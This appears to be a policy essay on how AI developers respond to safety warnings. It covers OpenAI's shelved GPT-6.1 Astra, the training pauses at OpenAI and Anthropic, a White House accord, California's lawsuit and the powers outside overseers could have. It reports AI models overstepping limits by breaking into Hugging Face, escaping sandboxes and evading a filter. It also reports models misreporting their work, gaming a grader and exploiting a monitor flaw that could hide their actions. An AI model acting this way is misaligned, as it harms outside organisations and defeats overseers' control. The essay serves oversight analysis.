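Safety concerns led OpenAI to shelve the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to put into ChatGPT and Codex in October. In internal tests, the model sometimes went beyond its assigned task without asking, and it didn't always tell users accurately what it had done. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*, in The Free Press Journal, reports that the model did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations but does not name them. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes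 Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

OpenAI paused GPT-6.1 Astra before the public had used it, which is good evidence that a voluntary check can stop a product. Part of the problem came from the model's persistence, which customers want. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that OpenAI had made the model less likely to give up on difficult tasks, and had to weigh that against the risk of unauthorised actions.

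The decision probably cost OpenAI less than it might seem, though, because GPT-6 Astra had come out less than four weeks earlier and customers still had a new model to buy. An agent that misreports its own work is also a poor product, even apart from safety. A harder test of whether adverse findings change decisions would be a model that customers love and that endangers only people who don't use it.

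### Warnings before and after harm

OpenAI reported that halting training caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", and its expanded monitoring uses roughly a fifth as much computing power as the work it monitors. Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy in the spring. The commentary *Anthropic has some alignment problems* describes Anthropic's summer pause in cyber evaluations as relatively minor and its training pause as more important, though apparently smaller than OpenAI's. But none of these halts lasted long enough to take a company out of competition. OpenAI halted training for 11 days in September, a tenth of the 110-day gap that Gomez and colleagues found between major model releases.

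Anthropic's spring halts show that a developer can act on early signs. In February its staff noticed Mythos Preview writing notes to "the reviewer" on tasks where nobody had mentioned one. They took this as a sign that the model was learning to please a grader instead of doing the work, and reverted to a version from before the habit appeared. During the April freeze, they flagged more than 10% of the training environments and reinstated them only after repairs. But Anthropic admits that its reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, and it suspects that the remaining flaws contributed to its models' attacks on real organisations.

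OpenAI's first pause in training, which lasted two weeks, came only after its agents had broken into Hugging Face and four other services that Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) does not name. The company acted quickly once it understood what had happened. On 20 July it shut down the container service it used for training, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. If reports are right that two employees complained of poor monitoring months before the attack, their warning did not stop the tests.

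OpenAI responded to the next warning before anyone was hurt. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out "critical" hacking ability in Astra, as its staff had concluded the night before. It then paused many Astra workloads until they met stricter security rules, though by then it was under scrutiny over Hugging Face.

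Even staff who intend to act on a warning may not stop the activity promptly. Under the monitoring rules that OpenAI published on 18 August, staff who receive a top-priority alert should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. On 20 September, a model in training that was trying to identify a person mentioned in a blog got around a filter and questioned an outside chatbot. Exame's *OpenAI reforça isolamento de IAs após acesso indevido à internet* (2026) reports that the monitor flagged this within 15 minutes and that someone began a review three minutes later. But the automatic stop that staff expected did not happen, and the run continued for about two and a half hours. If this was a top-priority alert, OpenAI missed its own deadline by about two hours.

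OpenAI used the 11-day pause that followed to have AI agents attack its research systems. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying the agents found ways to "escape sandboxes, move between systems, and reach the live internet". The pause therefore led to repairs, but OpenAI alone decided that they were good enough to resume training on 1 October.

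Three weeks later, METR and Redwood Research published the results of their earlier review of OpenAI's internal monitoring. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the reviewers it had patched the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

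Outside assessors have persuaded developers to repair filters and correct risk reports, but they played a small role in these seven halts. UK AISI's August report was one reason for Anthropic's summer pauses, but it described an accident in the institute's own tests. People outside the companies also hear about halts more often than about warnings that managers set aside, so a list of halts makes voluntary checks look more reliable than they are.

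### Anthropic's weaker promise to pause

A company can also promise in advance to stop if its guardrails fall short. In its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. On 24 February 2026 it replaced that policy with version 3.0. Semafor reported that month that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

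GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic's main reason is a collective action problem. The danger to the public depends on what all the leading developers do, so a company that slows down alone may fall behind without making anyone safer. Suppose the leading model has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe if a careful company builds it and a 3% chance if a careless one does. If the careful company stops and the careless one takes the lead, the risk triples.

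Other arguments for flexibility are also reasonable. A threshold that a company chose in 2023 may turn out to measure the wrong thing, and engineers may then spend months meeting a requirement that does little for safety. There may also be a long period when nobody can show whether a model is safe or dangerous, and a company that stopped alone then might persuade few others to join it.

But every developer can make the same argument about its rivals, and if they all accept it, nobody stops. The promise is also weakest when competition is closest, which is when staff are under the most pressure to finish guardrail tests quickly. The change weakens an assessor's adverse findings. Under the old policy, a finding that the protections were inadequate had a stated consequence, but now Anthropic can accept the finding and still argue that its competitors' progress justifies going ahead.

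The revision weakened Anthropic's promise to pause training, but Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) does contain rules for publishing risk reports and for choosing outside reviewers and giving them access. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since 8 July, keeps those sections and the appendix on competitors. Anthropic also paused some of its training that summer under the weaker promise, so it will evidently stop for a few weeks without a strict one. The old promise would have mattered most if Anthropic had needed to stop for many months while a rival moved ahead, a choice it has not yet faced.

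### The White House Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence partly addresses the problem of acting alone, because six companies accepted the same commitments on 29 September 2026. The signatories were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. The document is one page long. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, each company agreed to take four steps:

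1. Monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, especially for cyber, biological and chemical threats, and keep the models from getting into other systems in unintended ways.
2. Give an internal team the job of checking that these controls work and getting problems fixed.
3. Work with an independent external auditor or evaluator, who assesses the same controls.
4. Have an independent board committee receive reports from the internal team and the outsider, and make sure that the company fixes what they find.

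Suppose an outside auditor finds that a developer's biology filter fails in long conversations. Under the accord, she reports this to the board committee, which should make sure engineers repair the filter. Reporting to the committee is better than reporting to the head of product, but if the committee decides the flaw is minor, none of the four steps lets her appeal, publish her finding or delay a release.

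The accord also has no penalties. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that it creates no new regulatory requirements, although President Trump called it "morally binding". The law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) notes that the president described the approach as "self-policing". The accord sets no common testing method and appoints no common auditor. The companies are to meet regularly and write the standards themselves.

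The accord has had at least one visible effect. ITPro reported that when OpenAI named its four outside assessors in November, it said their work supported its commitments under the accord. A public promise also gives a company's safety staff something to cite when they argue with their managers. But it is hard to tell how much the accord contributed, because OpenAI had already promised in September to admit outsiders, and it named them in the week that California sued it.

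### California's suit against OpenAI

California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November 2026. The suit tests whether a court can impose consequences after the fact when a company hasn't acted on signs of danger. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes Bonta's office as calling the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable", because OpenAI allegedly used a flawed environment, without proper oversight, to test models it knew to be dangerous.

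IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* describes the state's two legal claims. The first is that OpenAI broke California's Unfair Competition Law by misleading people about the safety of its development and testing, and by letting its agents enter other organisations' systems. The second is that its conduct is a public nuisance, which in California means a harm to a community or a considerable number of people. According to the complaint, OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, which does not mean there were 80 confirmed cyberattacks.

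OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit seems to single out the company for a problem every major AI developer has identified. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) quotes him as saying OpenAI has made "an extensive and transparent effort" to understand and address the incidents. He pointed to its stronger safeguards and the technical and independent reports it has published. As of mid-November, no court had ruled on either claim.

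The state wants the court to order changes in OpenAI's practices, make the company give up profits from the alleged misconduct, and fine each defendant $2,500 per violation. If the court counted each of the 80 incidents as one violation, OpenAI's company and its foundation would owe a total of $400,000, which is trivial for a business of this size. A different way of counting violations could produce a much larger figure. An order to change how OpenAI tests its models would probably do more for safety than the fines.

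If the state wins its claim about misleading statements, voluntary promises could carry more legal weight than they appear to. A company that advertised outside audits under the accord and then ignored their results might face a similar claim. But developers' lawyers may respond by promising and recording less. Bonta's case relies partly on incidents and research that OpenAI disclosed, which gives other developers another reason not to look for such incidents. A court could weaken that incentive by imposing lighter penalties on developers that disclose problems promptly and heavier ones on those that conceal them.

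### What powers an overseer could have

A law or a contract with the developer can give an overseer more influence without putting her in charge of the company. The weakest power is to advise, but it encourages candour, because engineers can show an adviser their worst problems without fearing that she will use them against the company. Anthropic credits the British and American government testers with having "materially improved the security of our systems", although they could not order any repairs. But a developer can ignore private advice without anyone outside knowing.

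If an overseer can publish her findings, customers, investors and legislators can act on them, and the developer has to consider their reaction before ignoring her. The strongest objection is that the developer may respond by showing her less. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the AI Futures Project, told NPR that developers "have all the bargaining power". He wants the law to require outside evaluations and specify how extensive they should be.

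If an overseer can require a written reply, the developer can't respond to a finding with silence. It has to say by a fixed date whether it accepts the finding, what it will do and who is responsible. A board or a court can later compare that reply with what happened. The developer's engineers still decide how to fix the problem, so the overseer doesn't have to understand the system better than they do. However, the company's lawyers may write a reply that commits it to nothing. Public officials have more leverage than private assessors to get answers. After the Hugging Face attack, a group of state attorneys general demanded answers from OpenAI, as the Iowa Attorney General announced. In October, California Attorney General Rob Bonta's office subpoenaed the company.

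An overseer who can require a re-test doesn't have to take the developer's word that a repair works. With this power, METR and Redwood could have checked OpenAI's patches, and UK AISI could have insisted on a working version of the repaired GPT-5.5 guardrails. The main objection is that re-tests use up scarce expert time and that an overseer could keep finding reasons for another round. A contract could limit each re-test to the claim that failed and set a deadline of, say, two weeks.

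The power to delay a release is the only one of these that keeps a dangerous model from the public while the developer and the assessor argue. It would also help with the rushed schedules that assessors complain about, because developers would have good reason to contact them earlier. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies AI capabilities, told NPR that outsiders often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release.

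The argument against letting an overseer delay a release is that a mistaken or biased overseer could keep a useful product from everyone, including the security engineers who need it for defence. Whether a delay is worthwhile depends on how likely the suspected flaw is to be real. If a two-week delay would cost a developer and its customers $100 million and a real flaw would cause $10 billion of harm that the delay would prevent, the delay is worthwhile when the chance that the flaw is real exceeds 1%. An overseer and a developer may disagree widely about that chance, so a third party, such as a court or an independent board committee, should be able to review the decision quickly.

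Even this power applies only to releases. To prevent an accident in an internal test, like the attack on Hugging Face, an overseer would need the power to halt training and testing inside the company.
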